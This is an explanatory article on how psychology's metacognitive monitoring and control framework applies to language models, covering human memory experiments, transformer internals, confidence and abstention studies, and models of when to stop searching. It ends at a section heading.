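# Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive control in language models

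## Background: two levels of thinking, and how a language model produces an answer

Metacognition is a person's ability to keep track of their own remembering, learning and reasoning, and to regulate them. Psychologists call the first part monitoring and the second control. For example, a person may sense that an answer is probably wrong (monitoring) and then search memory again or leave the question blank (control). Researchers apply the same division to large language models, the neural networks that produce the text of chatbots. In these models, monitoring is a signal of confidence or error, and control is a step such as declining to answer, re-checking or changing strategy. Good monitoring does not guarantee good control, since a model may carry accurate information about its likely errors and still give the doubtful answer.

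The experimental work began with human memory. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart showed that people who fail to recall an answer can still predict, better than chance, whether they will recognise it later. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the child psychologist John Flavell coined the words "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the 1970s. The two-level framework that psychologists still use dates from 1990.

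### The framework of Nelson and Narens

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, start from three principles. The first is that cognitive processes fall into two or more interrelated levels. In the two-level case an object level does the task itself, such as learning a word or retrieving a name, and a meta level oversees it. (The terms come from the mathematician David Hilbert's metamathematics and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's metalanguage.)

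The second principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation that changes as the task proceeds. Nelson and Narens base this principle on Conant and Ashby, who argued in 1970 that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal state.

Two relations connect the levels, each defined by the direction in which information flows. Monitoring is the flow from the object level to the meta level, and it updates the meta level's model. Control is the flow from the meta level to the object level, and it starts, continues or stops an action by changing the state of the object-level process or replacing that process with another. Nelson and Narens compare the two relations to a telephone handset. A speaker learns nothing about the other end of the line by talking, and similarly, a system that issues commands needs a separate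 channel to receive information.

The arrangement is lopsided on purpose. The meta level has a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens draw three arrangements that fail their definition:

- A mechanism without feedback sends commands down and receives nothing back, like a heating system on a timer.
- A spy has information about the system and no influence on it. Their example is a time traveller who may not affect history.
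- Two equal parties exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other, like two department chairmen discussing their departments.

All three have counterparts in software. For example, a confidence score that nothing acts on is monitoring without control. If a rule makes a program re-check every answer, whatever its quality, that is control without feedback.

The definition of metacognitive monitoring doesn't require it to be accurate, and inaccurate monitoring can still drive behaviour. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, and study both what introspection gets right and how it is distorted.

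Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how explicit monitoring must be to count as metacognition. According to the encyclopedia, some count uncertainty as metacognitive only if the thinker makes a judgment about it. Others also accept feelings, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of the tongue, and so attribute metacognition to monkeys and to infants who cannot yet describe a mental state.

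### A student before an exam

Nelson and Narens give the example of a college student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she must know each item, which is her *norm of study*. She sets it higher if the exam is weeks away, because she expects to forget. She then looks over the material and makes *ease-of-learning judgments*, which are predictions about what will be hard to learn. Since she has learned nothing yet, these rest largely on inference. She uses them to plan how much time to give each item and which method to use. In experiments that Nelson ran with R. J. Leonesio in 1988, people spent longer studying the items they had expected to find harder.

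While studying, she makes *judgments of learning*, which are predictions of how well she will later remember items she can recall now. When the judgment for an item reaches the norm of study, she moves on. Otherwise she gives the item more time or switches strategy, and the cycle repeats. For items she cannot recall now, she has a *feeling of knowing*, a judgment that the item is in memory anyway or that she will remember it on a later test.

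During the exam, a rapid initial feeling of knowing, which arises faster than recall itself, determines whether the student searches her memory for an answer at all. People with a stronger feeling of knowing search longer before giving up. Once an answer comes to mind, she forms *confidence* in it. Unlike the other judgments, confidence concerns an answer she has already retrieved. The corresponding control decision is whether to write that answer down. In Nelson and Narens's account, she does so if her confidence exceeds a threshold.

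The threshold can apparently change without any change in memory. People give more wrong answers after taking marijuana but recall just as many right ones. In an experiment on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers at high altitude, again with no change in correct recall.

Such judgments can be accurate in two ways. Discrimination is how reliably confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Suppose a student gets half her answers right, and is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one. Her discrimination is perfect, but she is badly overconfident, because her confidence averages 85% and only 50% of her answers are right.

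Two experiments in the chapter bear on whether self-monitoring uses information specific to oneself. In the first, a participant failed to recall the answers to 15 general-knowledge questions, then ranked the questions by how likely she was to recognise each answer. An observer who had watched her try, and a judge who had not, also ranked the questions for her. The participant predicted her own results better than the judge did, with the observer in between, so she had some information of her own, though not much. In the second, people's predictions about themselves correlated with their later recognition at 0.28 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the proportion of other people who could recall each answer correlated with it at 0.38. Much of what seems to be self-knowledge may be knowledge of which questions are hard, and the same may be true of language models' confidence.

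Monitoring can also fail to detect information that the object level has absorbed. When experimenters flashed the correct answer very briefly on a screen, recall rose to 28%, compared with 10% when they flashed nonsense, but the feeling of knowing did not change significantly.

### The 49% result

In one of their 1988 experiments, Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item at their own pace until they were sure they would recall it. Krinsky (1993) reports in *Serial position and the "labor-in-vain" effect* that the items were 27 consonant trigrams, which are meaningless strings of three consonants. On the test that followed, the participants recalled 49% of them.

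This looks like bad monitoring, since they thought they knew the strings and did not. Nelson and Narens suggest that a person who judges an item right after studying it may be consulting short-term memory, where the item is still fresh, while the exam will draw on long-term memory. Dunlosky and Nelson (1994) make the more general claim that people judge by what they retrieve at the moment of judging, so if that does not predict later recall, the judgment won't either.

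But the same 49% would appear if monitoring had worked and control had failed. The participants may have known that many strings were shaky and stopped regardless, out of boredom or because more effort seemed pointless. Some evidence points this way. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, describe an unpublished experiment of 1983 in which learners spent the most time on the hardest word pairs and then judged, correctly, that these were still the ones they were least likely to recall. They were not fooling themselves about which items were weak, and they stopped anyway. (This concerns ranking only. The same learners could have been too optimistic about the whole list.)

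Monitoring and control can also both work without the object level responding. Nelson and Leonesio compared instructions that stressed accuracy with instructions that stressed speed. Under the accuracy instructions, people spent up to ten seconds more per item but gained very little, so Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect". Metcalfe and Kornell (2003), in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time*, found a similar pattern with English–Spanish word pairs. Raising the time for a set of three pairs from 5 seconds to as much as 60 improved recall by 21 percentage points for easy pairs and 16 for medium ones. For difficult pairs, the gain was only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

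The recall score alone can't separate the several unknowns that affect it. An experimenter also needs at least the learner's judgment of each item at the moment of stopping. If learners gave judgments near 100% but recalled only 49%, their monitoring was at fault. If they gave judgments near 50% and stopped anyway, despite instructions to go on until certain, the fault was in their control. The same reasoning applies to a language model that answers a question wrongly when it could have declined.

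A correlation between the two measurements doesn't show which causes the other. The usual assumption is that people study an item longer because they judge it hard. Koriat and colleagues argue that people often do the reverse, giving an item the time it seems to need and then inferring from the effort it took that it is hard. The two accounts make opposite predictions. If learners spend time in order to reach a goal, more time should go with higher judgments of learning, but if they infer difficulty from the time spent, more time should go with lower ones. Koriat and colleagues found evidence of both, sometimes within one task.

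People's choices also don't follow their judgments closely. Kornell and Bjork (2008) observe that monitoring is useful only when combined with an effective control strategy. The *coupling* between monitoring and control is the degree to which control decisions follow monitoring judgments. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026), in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, measured it indirectly. One group judged how well they would remember each of 60 words, and another group chose which words to study again. Font and word frequency affected the choices less than the judgments. Some people mostly chose the kinds of words that tend to be judged less memorable, as the theory predicts, while others did the reverse. Loose coupling is therefore normal in humans, and finding it in a machine would not by itself show that the machine lacks a meta level.

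### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Transformers*. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. One model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token position. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input, unlike its weights, which are set in training and stay the same across inputs.

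In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector already at that position. If that vector is h, attention changes it to h + a, and the feed-forward network then changes it to h + a + m. (Normalisation steps complicate this slightly.) Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel, because later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added.

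Attention in these models is *causal*: each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole input, and the prediction of the next token comes from there. At the top of the stack the network converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the score of token w, then

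p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and T, the temperature, is a setting that is normally 1. One run of this kind, from input to probabilities, is a *forward pass*.

A forward pass gives probabilities for only one token, the next one. To produce a sentence, a program runs the *token-by-token loop*. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps: the program starts with some text, chooses the next token using the model's probabilities, then appends that token and repeats. Each token the model produces therefore becomes input to later passes. The simplest way to choose is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. Raising the sampling temperature makes the probabilities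 more even, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often.

The probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives probability 0.70 to the token "Can" and then, after "Can", 0.98 to "berra". The *answer probability* is the product, about 0.69. Under greedy decoding, the model used these same probabilities to select the answer, so it is debatable whether reading them counts as monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense. A user can instead ask the model how sure it is. The model produces this reply, its *verbal confidence*, through further passes through the loop, and it need not agree with the answer probability.

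Researchers can also work on the activations directly, and most of the evidence about internal monitoring depends on four techniques.

*Probing* looks for information in a model's activations without changing them. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a version in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a vector of activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

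*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, as in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025). If researchers add a vector that represents "confident" and the model then declines fewer questions, they have evidence that the representation affects how often the model declines and is not merely correlated with it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents *patching* as a common method of intervention. A researcher records the model's activations on two different inputs, then repeats one of the runs with a single activation copied in from the other, and checks whether the output changes.

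*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If a behaviour then disappears, this suggests that it depended on the component, but zeroing can also disrupt behaviours for unrelated reasons by pushing the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

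## What plays each part when the framework is applied to a language model

Nelson and Narens defined the two levels by the information that passes between them and did not specify what either level is made of. Researchers who apply the framework to a language model therefore have to choose which process counts as the object level, which as the meta level, and what to measure as monitoring and as control, and they choose differently. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

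### The usual assignments

Confidence studies are the simplest application of the framework. The object level is the process that produces the answer. The researcher reads the answer's probability or asks the model to state its confidence, then checks whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Nothing then acts on that confidence, so these studies do not measure control.

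Abstention studies also require the model to make a decision. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), for example, a model answers a question and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer.

As Liu and colleagues describe, some researchers study a model's activations by training a classifier, called a probe, to tell correct from incorrect answers. Others borrow neurofeedback, a method in which people see a live score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. They show the model scores computed from its activations and ask it to report or shift them, so the model itself, rather than the researcher's classifier, does the monitoring.

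When a model reasons in writing, the object level and the meta level appear in the same text. *Meta-R1* (2025) describes a system that monitors the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The system searches for keywords, such as "let" and "assume" in derivations or "wait" and "alternatively" at a change of strategy, and uses them to detect mistakes in single steps and flaws in the method.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to a multi-call system, which runs a model several times. The object level is the model's attempts to solve a problem. At the meta level, the model provides the monitoring by rating its own chances of success, and a small classifier outside the model provides the control by using those ratings to decide whether to try again. The levels are still not fully separate, because the model writes each solution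 and its rating in a single call.

| Kind of study | Object level | Meta level | Monitoring measure | Control measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Producing the answer | Whatever process yields the confidence, usually unspecified | How well answer probability or verbal confidence separates right from wrong answers | None |
| Abstention | Producing a candidate answer | The process that decides whether to give it | Confidence, or the difference in withdrawal rates between wrong and right answers | Declining, withdrawing or delegating |
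| Activation | The computation behind the answer | An assumed process that reads this computation | Accuracy of a probe, or of the model's reports on its activations | Shift in the activations when the task calls for one |
| Written reasoning | Steps that solve the problem | Passages that assess those steps | Expressions of doubt, detected errors | Backtracking, changing method, stopping |
| Multi-call systems | Attempts at a solution | Rating calls and the program that uses them | Scores from the rating calls | Retrying, stopping, choosing among attempts |

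### Monitor-Generate-Verify

From these assignments, researchers know what to measure, but not how monitoring would lead to control from one moment to the next. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) try to fill this gap by writing the psychological theories as algorithms. They argue that most reasoning systems generate an answer immediately and check it afterwards, and that checking seldom fixes an answer whose opening steps are bad. They cite an estimate that such false starts lower performance by nearly 20%. They therefore put a monitoring stage before generation.

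They turn Nelson and Narens's account into two loops, one for study and one for retrieval. The study loop begins by computing the norm of study, N = ρ(1 + δ), where ρ is the target score on the test and δ is the expected loss from forgetting. A learner who wants 90% and expects to lose 20% needs 0.9 × 1.2, or 108% mastery. (If judgments of learning are probabilities, no item can ever reach 108% and the loop never ends, so a working version would need a scale with room for overlearning.)

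The program then rates each item and divides the study time in inverse proportion to the ratings. If two items are rated 0.2 and 0.8, the first gets 80% of the time and the second gets 20%. This rule gives the most time to the hardest items, where Metcalfe and Kornell's participants gained least from study time. The rest of the loop follows the exam student's cycle of judging and restudying.

The retrieval loop is closer to what a language model does when it answers a question:

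1. *Monitor.* Two counters collect evidence, one that the answer is in memory and one that it is not. If there is too little evidence overall, the program searches intensively. If there is enough and the positive counter leads, it searches normally. Otherwise it gives up.
2. *Generate.* The program selects cues from the question and runs an automatic search, which returns a candidate answer or nothing.
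3. *Verify.* The program rates its confidence in the candidate and outputs it if the rating reaches a threshold. If not, it records the attempt, lowers its thresholds and returns to the first step. If the search found nothing and the negative counter leads, it ends without an answer.

The thresholds fall as λ = λ₀ · exp(−α · burden), where the burden is the number of cycles plus the number of failed attempts. If the confidence threshold starts at 0.8 and α is 0.1, it drops to 0.59 at a burden of 3, so a candidate with confidence 0.6 that failed at first would now pass. Nelson and Narens had suggested that people lower their standards when further search turns up nothing better, but the exponential form is Oh and Gobet's own choice.

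Oh and Gobet present no experiments. Their algorithm fixes the order of operations but doesn't specify how to compute "feel" and "assess", the functions that do the monitoring. For language models, they suggest using token probabilities, the entropy of those probabilities (how spread out they are) or explicit evidence counters. The scheme can help an engineer find which part a reasoning system lacks, but it can't show whether a transformer already has a process that performs the function of "feel".

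### When to stop searching

Oh and Gobet stipulate their thresholds. Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, instead derive the stopping point from costs and benefits. They model human recall as a noisy climb towards a threshold. At each time step, progress z grows by a random amount:

z(t) = z(t − 1) + x(t),

where x(t) comes from a normal distribution whose mean, v, is the strength of the memory. When z reaches the threshold, the memory comes to mind.

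The meta level cannot observe v directly, so it infers v from the progress z and the elapsed time t by Bayes' rule. With little prior knowledge, the estimate is close to z/t, the average rate of progress. This changing estimate is the model's version of the feeling of knowing. Callaway and colleagues assume that the meta level observes z exactly, which they call a simplification and not a claim about people.

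Searching is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit outweighs the expected effort. Both depend on later decisions, since someone who can give up early expects to spend less effort than someone committed to going on. Callaway and colleagues therefore treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each affects the next situation, and solve it backwards from the last moment.

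A simplified version shows how this works. A quiz contestant earns 10 points for recalling a name, loses 2 points for each second of searching, and has at most three seconds. Recalling the name takes two pieces of progress. Each second of searching yields one piece with probability 0.8 if the memory is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and at the start the contestant considers the two equally likely. The table works backward from the last decision to the first.

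| Seconds used | Pieces found | Chance the memory is strong | Expected value of searching on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 | Continue |
| 2 | 0 | 6% | −2 (too late to succeed) | Stop |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.68 × 10 + 0.32 × 3 − 2 = 5.76 | Continue |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.32 × 3 − 2 = −1.04 | Stop |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 × 5.76 − 2 = 0.88 | Start |

(The 0.68 is the chance of progress when the memory is 80% likely to be strong: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.)

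The contestant should search for one second and continue only if that brings progress, which earns 0.88 points on average. If the contestant can't sense partial progress, searching until the name comes or time runs out succeeds half the time, so it earns 5 points on average but loses 5.32. Shorter blind searches do worse, and the best choice is not to start. In this example, monitoring and the freedom to stop help only when the contestant has both.

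A stronger initial feeling of knowing also justifies a longer search. If the contestant starts out 80% sure that the memory is strong, it is worth continuing to search after finding nothing in the first second.

The full model predicts that people recall strong memories sooner and take longer to give up on them. Only the second prediction depends on a meta level, because a strong memory reaches the threshold quickly whether or not anything monitors it. Callaway and colleagues had people learn 40 pairs of images and words, and analysed data from 506 participants. Two rounds of pretests measured how well each person knew each pair before the final trials, where people could skip a pair without penalty. This order meant that a long search on a final trial could not have affected the measure of memory strength. The results matched the predicted patterns, with a moderate quantitative fit.

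Short, confident answers to easy questions are weak evidence that a language model has a meta level. How long the model persists when it is making no progress is more informative. The nearest equivalent that Oh and Gobet describe is a 2024 training method by De Sabbata and colleagues. It rewards a model for reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable and subtracts a penalty for every token. Models trained this way write less on easy problems, but a model could learn to do that by recognising easy questions from their wording, without tracking its own progress.

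### Five possible states and the evidence for each

Monitoring and control can each be present or absent, and when both are present they may or may not be coupled. Each of the five resulting states needs its own evidence:

- Neither component: no signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the model never changes course, even when errors are costly and it has a way out. These are negative findings, so they hold only for the signals and incentives that the experimenter tried.
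- Monitoring only: a signal separates right from wrong answers, but the model carries on in the same way whatever the signal, again with costly errors and a way out.
- Control only: the model declines, re-checks or changes strategy, but no signal separates right from wrong answers.
- Both, uncoupled: such a signal exists and the model sometimes declines, but its refusals don't follow the signal. They may follow the topic of the question, for example.
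- Both, coupled: the model declines more often when the signal is worse, including among questions of similar difficulty. To show that the signal causes the refusals, the experimenter must also change the signal and see the refusals change.

Cacioli measures coupling by the "withdraw delta", the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. If it withdraws 24 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones, its delta is 60% − 10%, or 50 percentage points. The delta is zero if the model withdraws every answer or none.

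A blanket refusal policy is control without monitoring, since it needs no information about the answers. The model may still carry an accurate signal that the policy ignores, but detecting it requires a separate measurement. Never refusing shows an absence of control and is not evidence for or against monitoring. Cacioli describes the models that kept nearly all their answers as "consistent with monitoring without control", which is true, but the same behaviour is just as consistent with having neither. The absence of control may also be specific to the test, because a model with excellent monitoring and control should still answer every question if wrong answers carry no penalty.

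*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating AI agents, makes a better-supported case that models have monitoring without control. It cites evidence that models' stated confidence correlates with correctness, and separate evidence that models fail to use such signals when they choose actions. This is the right kind of argument, but it is firm only if both findings hold for the same model on the same questions.

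### How well the framework fits

Some terms have changed meaning when applied to models. "Judgment of learning" originally meant a person's prediction about a later test. Cao and colleagues use it for the model's rating of the answer it has just produced, which Nelson and Narens would call confidence. Cao and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" for a rating made before any attempt, which is closer to the original use.

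The change matters when researchers apply human findings to models. Nelson and Narens reported preliminary results in which people's judgments of learning became more accurate after a short delay, presumably because they then had to consult long-term memory. There is no reason to expect a delay to help a model rate an answer that is still in its context. A judgment of learning in the original sense requires a later memory test. Liu and colleagues describe experiments with such a test, in which GPT models largely failed to predict their own memory performance.

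A more serious gap concerns the second principle, that the meta level contains a model of the object level. Callaway and colleagues' meta level has one, since it predicts how the search will go if it continues. Most studies of language models test only whether a number goes up and down with correctness. As with people's predictions about themselves, that number could come largely from a sense of which questions are hard. Cao and colleagues found that post-answer ratings varied 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, as one would expect if the ratings mostly reflect the problem. (Attempts at one problem may also simply be alike in quality.)

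There is still a good case for using the framework as a functional template. Nelson and Narens wrote that their approach needs no assumptions about the lowest level of detail, so it does not depend on a particular mechanism. Malmberg (2008), in *Investigating Metacognitive Control in a Global Memory Framework*, observes that psychologists who study metamemory work largely independently of those who study the structure of memory, and takes this as a sign of how much the framework has yielded. Separating monitoring from control also helps engineers identify what to fix, which is the signal if it is poor, or the policy if the model ignores a good signal. Cao and colleagues claim only this functional use of the framework, and call their system "an operational translation" of the principle.

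The objection is that, without the second principle, almost any feedback loop qualifies as metacognition. A thermostat would qualify because it receives information about a room and switches the heating on and off. *AI Training Manager* (2026) applies the roles broadly, with the training of a model as the object level and a supervising system that monitors and corrects the training within set limits. This may be useful engineering, but calling it metacognition adds little to describing it as feedback control.

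The template is still usable in practice despite this objection, since one can test for monitoring and control without settling what carries them out. But the objection is a reason not to infer a meta level from a confidence score and a refusal. To support that conclusion, the evaluating process should predict how the answering process would behave in other conditions, such as whether a hint would help or a second attempt would succeed. It should also predict this better than an outside system that sees the same question and answer.

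## Can a transformer contain a separate meta level? Arguments from its architecture

A transformer uses the same layers and the same weights for every token, whether the token belongs to an answer or to a comment on that answer. This looks like an argument against a separate meta level. How good an argument it is depends on the meaning of "separate", which can be any of these:

- Different components. Some layers or weights answer and others evaluate. Ablation would show this if removing some components ruined the evaluation and spared the answers, while removing others did the reverse.
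- Different representations. The same components carry both, but the evaluation has its own directions in the activations. A probe would show this if it told right answers from wrong ones among answers with equal answer probability.
- Different causal effects. Steering can change whether the model abstains without changing which answer it favours, and can also change the answer without changing the evaluation.
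- A different computation over the same knowledge. To name Australia's capital, a model goes from the country to a city. To judge "Canberra", it can go from the city back to the country. The sign of this would be that the two procedures make partly different mistakes, although a false fact in the model's memory could mislead both.

Two systems can be separate in one sense but not in another. For example, two copies of a model running on two machines are different components, but they miss the same errors.

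### One forward pass

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines a forward pass precisely enough to trace where information can go. Here, h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and h(i, 0) is the token's initial vector. Layer ℓ computes h(i, ℓ) from h(i, ℓ − 1) and, through attention, from the vectors h(j, ℓ − 1) at earlier positions j.

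Information therefore only moves upwards. If layer 12 slightly favours "Canberra" over "Sydney", layer 20 can compute how small the margin is, so monitoring within one pass is possible. But layer 20 can't make layer 12 run again or run differently. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so layer 20 can at most add a vector that cancels layer 12's contribution before that contribution affects the output.

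Whether this counts as control depends on where the object level ends. If the object level is layers 1 to 12, layer 20 overrides its result but doesn't influence the process, which has already finished. If the object level also includes layers 21 to 32, layer 20 influences a process that is still running. In both cases, the object level runs only once per forward pass.

### The token-by-token loop

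Suppose a 32-layer model reads "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra" as two tokens, "Can" and "berra", followed by a newline. The forward pass at the question mark predicts "Can", the pass at "Can" predicts "berra", and the pass at "berra" predicts the newline.

Suppose that at the question mark, layer 20 represents the fact that Sydney was a close rival. The vectors from that pass remain available to attention at later positions, but layer ℓ draws only on vectors from layer ℓ − 1. So at "Can", "berra" and the newline, only layers 21 to 32 can use the information about Sydney. Information from higher layers can reach the lower layers only through the chosen token. "Can" shows that Canberra was chosen, but not that its probability was 0.70 or that Sydney came second.

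| Information | Where it arises | What can use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney was a close rival | Question mark, layer 20 | Layers 21–32, there and at later positions |
| "Can" had probability 0.70 | Question mark, above layer 32 | No later layer directly |
| "Can" was the token chosen | After the first pass | Every layer at later positions |
| The finished answer looks doubtful | Newline, layer 25 (say) | Layers 26–32, there and at later positions, or every later layer if the model writes the doubt down |

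The answer probability comes from the top layer's vector, which no layer attends to (second row). A later position can attend to nothing higher than the vector from layer 31, and only its own top layer can do that. When a user asks a model how sure it was, the model therefore has to estimate the probability because it can't look it up. This is one reason to expect verbal confidence and answer probability to differ.

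The route through the token can also carry little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, though a network surely doesn't use all of them.

By the newline, the model has the whole answer as input and a sign that the answer is over, and some studies of activations report a stored evaluation there. This evaluation comes too late to change "Canberra", but it can make the model add a caveat, state low confidence or, as reasoning models do, write "wait" and start again. If the model writes its doubt down, even the lowest layers can use it in the next passes. This is the fullest form of control available in a standard transformer, because a doubt that stays in the activations reaches only the layers above it.

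### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Moving information to a later position also takes it up a layer, so no path from input to output can have more than 32 steps unless it goes through a chosen token. A longer prompt lets the network do more in parallel, but not in a longer sequence of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal analyzed how this limit affects which problems a transformer can solve on inputs of any length n, given a number of intermediate tokens that may grow with n.

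| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, moves to one of a fixed set of states. Such a machine can track the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer can do this for every length of input without intermediate tokens. With one token per swap, a transformer can write down each new order and continue from there, using the token as what Merrill and Sabharwal call "a kind of recurrent state". *Chain-of-Thought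 Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some experimental support from a small model that used its written tokens to store intermediate values on two synthetic tasks.

The positive theorems assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The negative theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may still handle every case a user would try.

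They also don't prove that a single pass can't monitor, since comparing a confidence signal with a threshold takes very little depth. A single pass can't, in general, repeat a long serial calculation to see whether the result was right. But written steps help with monitoring as well as answering, because a single pass could use them to check the calculation. Each order of the cups should follow from the one before by a single swap, so the network can check all the lines in parallel and then combine the results.

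The depth limit makes it harder for a transformer to satisfy Nelson and Narens's second principle, that the meta level contains a model of the object level. A meta level that tried to predict a long reasoning process by simulating it would run out of layers almost immediately, so it would have to rely on a cruder forecast, such as "attempts at problems like this usually fail".

### First-order and second-order confidence

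The wiring leaves room for a second evaluation but doesn't show that one exists. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out how confidence should behave with and without one. Their models concern a person who judges whether a stimulus is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = +1). The person receives a noisy sample X from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ, and answers "right" if X is above zero. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

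P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X/σ²)).

In the *first-order* model, confidence comes from the same sample as the answer. In Fleming and Daw's example, a stimulus moves left but yields a sample of +0.05. The person wrongly answers "right", and if σ is 1, their confidence is 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52%. Confidence cannot be below 50%, because a sample that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left".

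In the *second-order* model, confidence depends on the person's answer and a second sample, which may be correlated with the first. Suppose the second sample is −1.5, again with σ = 1, and its noise is independent of the noise in the first. Alone, this sample favours "left" by 20 to 1. But the answer "right" is also evidence, since a person with this much noise says "right" on 84% of rightward trials and only 16% of leftward ones, which favours "right" by 5.3 to 1. Together, the odds are 3.8 to 1 against the answer, so confidence is 21% and the person has detected the error.

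The less correlated the two samples are, the more separable the two levels are. If the correlation is 1 and the samples are equally noisy, they are identical and the second-order model reduces to the first-order one. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the model detects the most errors when the second sample is precise and only weakly correlated with the first.

However, error detection alone doesn't establish a second evaluator. Fleming and Daw also describe a *postdecisional* model, in which the person keeps collecting evidence after answering. If the sample of +0.05 is followed by one of −0.9, the sum is −0.85 and confidence in "right" drops to 15%. The process that produced the answer has also detected the error, by running for longer. This is a serious rival explanation for any confidence signal found after a language model's answer, because by then the model has done more computation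 on the question.

The second-order model differs in that the act of choosing affects confidence. The answer gives the evaluator information about a decision process that it can't fully observe. Fleming and Daw point to an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong decisions better when they gave them after deciding than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found a similar benefit in two further experiments.

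A transformer's architecture puts its lower layers in something like the second-order situation. At later positions, they can't access the upper-layer state that selected the token "Can", so anything they contribute to evaluating that state has to start from the token. The upper layers at those positions can access most of the state directly, so they have much less to infer.

### Detecting errors when there are many options

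The claim that a first-order system can't detect its own errors depends on there being only two options, the only case Fleming and Daw modelled. With two options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 50%. With k options, the minimum is 1/k. Suppose a model is asked where a minor poet was born and gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15 to four towns, with the remaining 0.30 spread thinly over others. It picks the first, which is 80% likely to be wrong, even though every other town is less likely to be right.

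Fleming and Daw define error detection as rating the chosen option below an alternative. With two options, this is the same as rating the choice as probably wrong. With more options, a first-order system can rate its choice above every alternative and still give it less than a 50% chance of being correct, which is enough for it to abstain.

Language models can sometimes do the former as well, because they don't always pick their most probable answer. If a model gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 but happens to sample "no", the same probabilities then favour "yes". Greedy decoding can have a similar effect over several tokens. Suppose the first token wins by 0.40 to 0.35, but its best continuation has probability 0.3 and the rival's has 0.9. The model gives an answer with probability 0.12 when one with probability 0.315 was available. (To find this out, it would have to run the branch it didn't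 take.)

Abstaining on hard questions is therefore poor evidence for a second-order evaluation. Researchers who study animal behaviour have had the same debate. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes a small artificial network that evolved to decline memory tests. It reports the objection that first-order explanations may account for many experiments of this kind, and that true metacognition requires a second-order representation. By that standard, a threshold on answer probability isn't metacognition. An evaluation that separates right from wrong answers at the *same* answer probability would be a much better candidate.

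### Networks that bet on other networks

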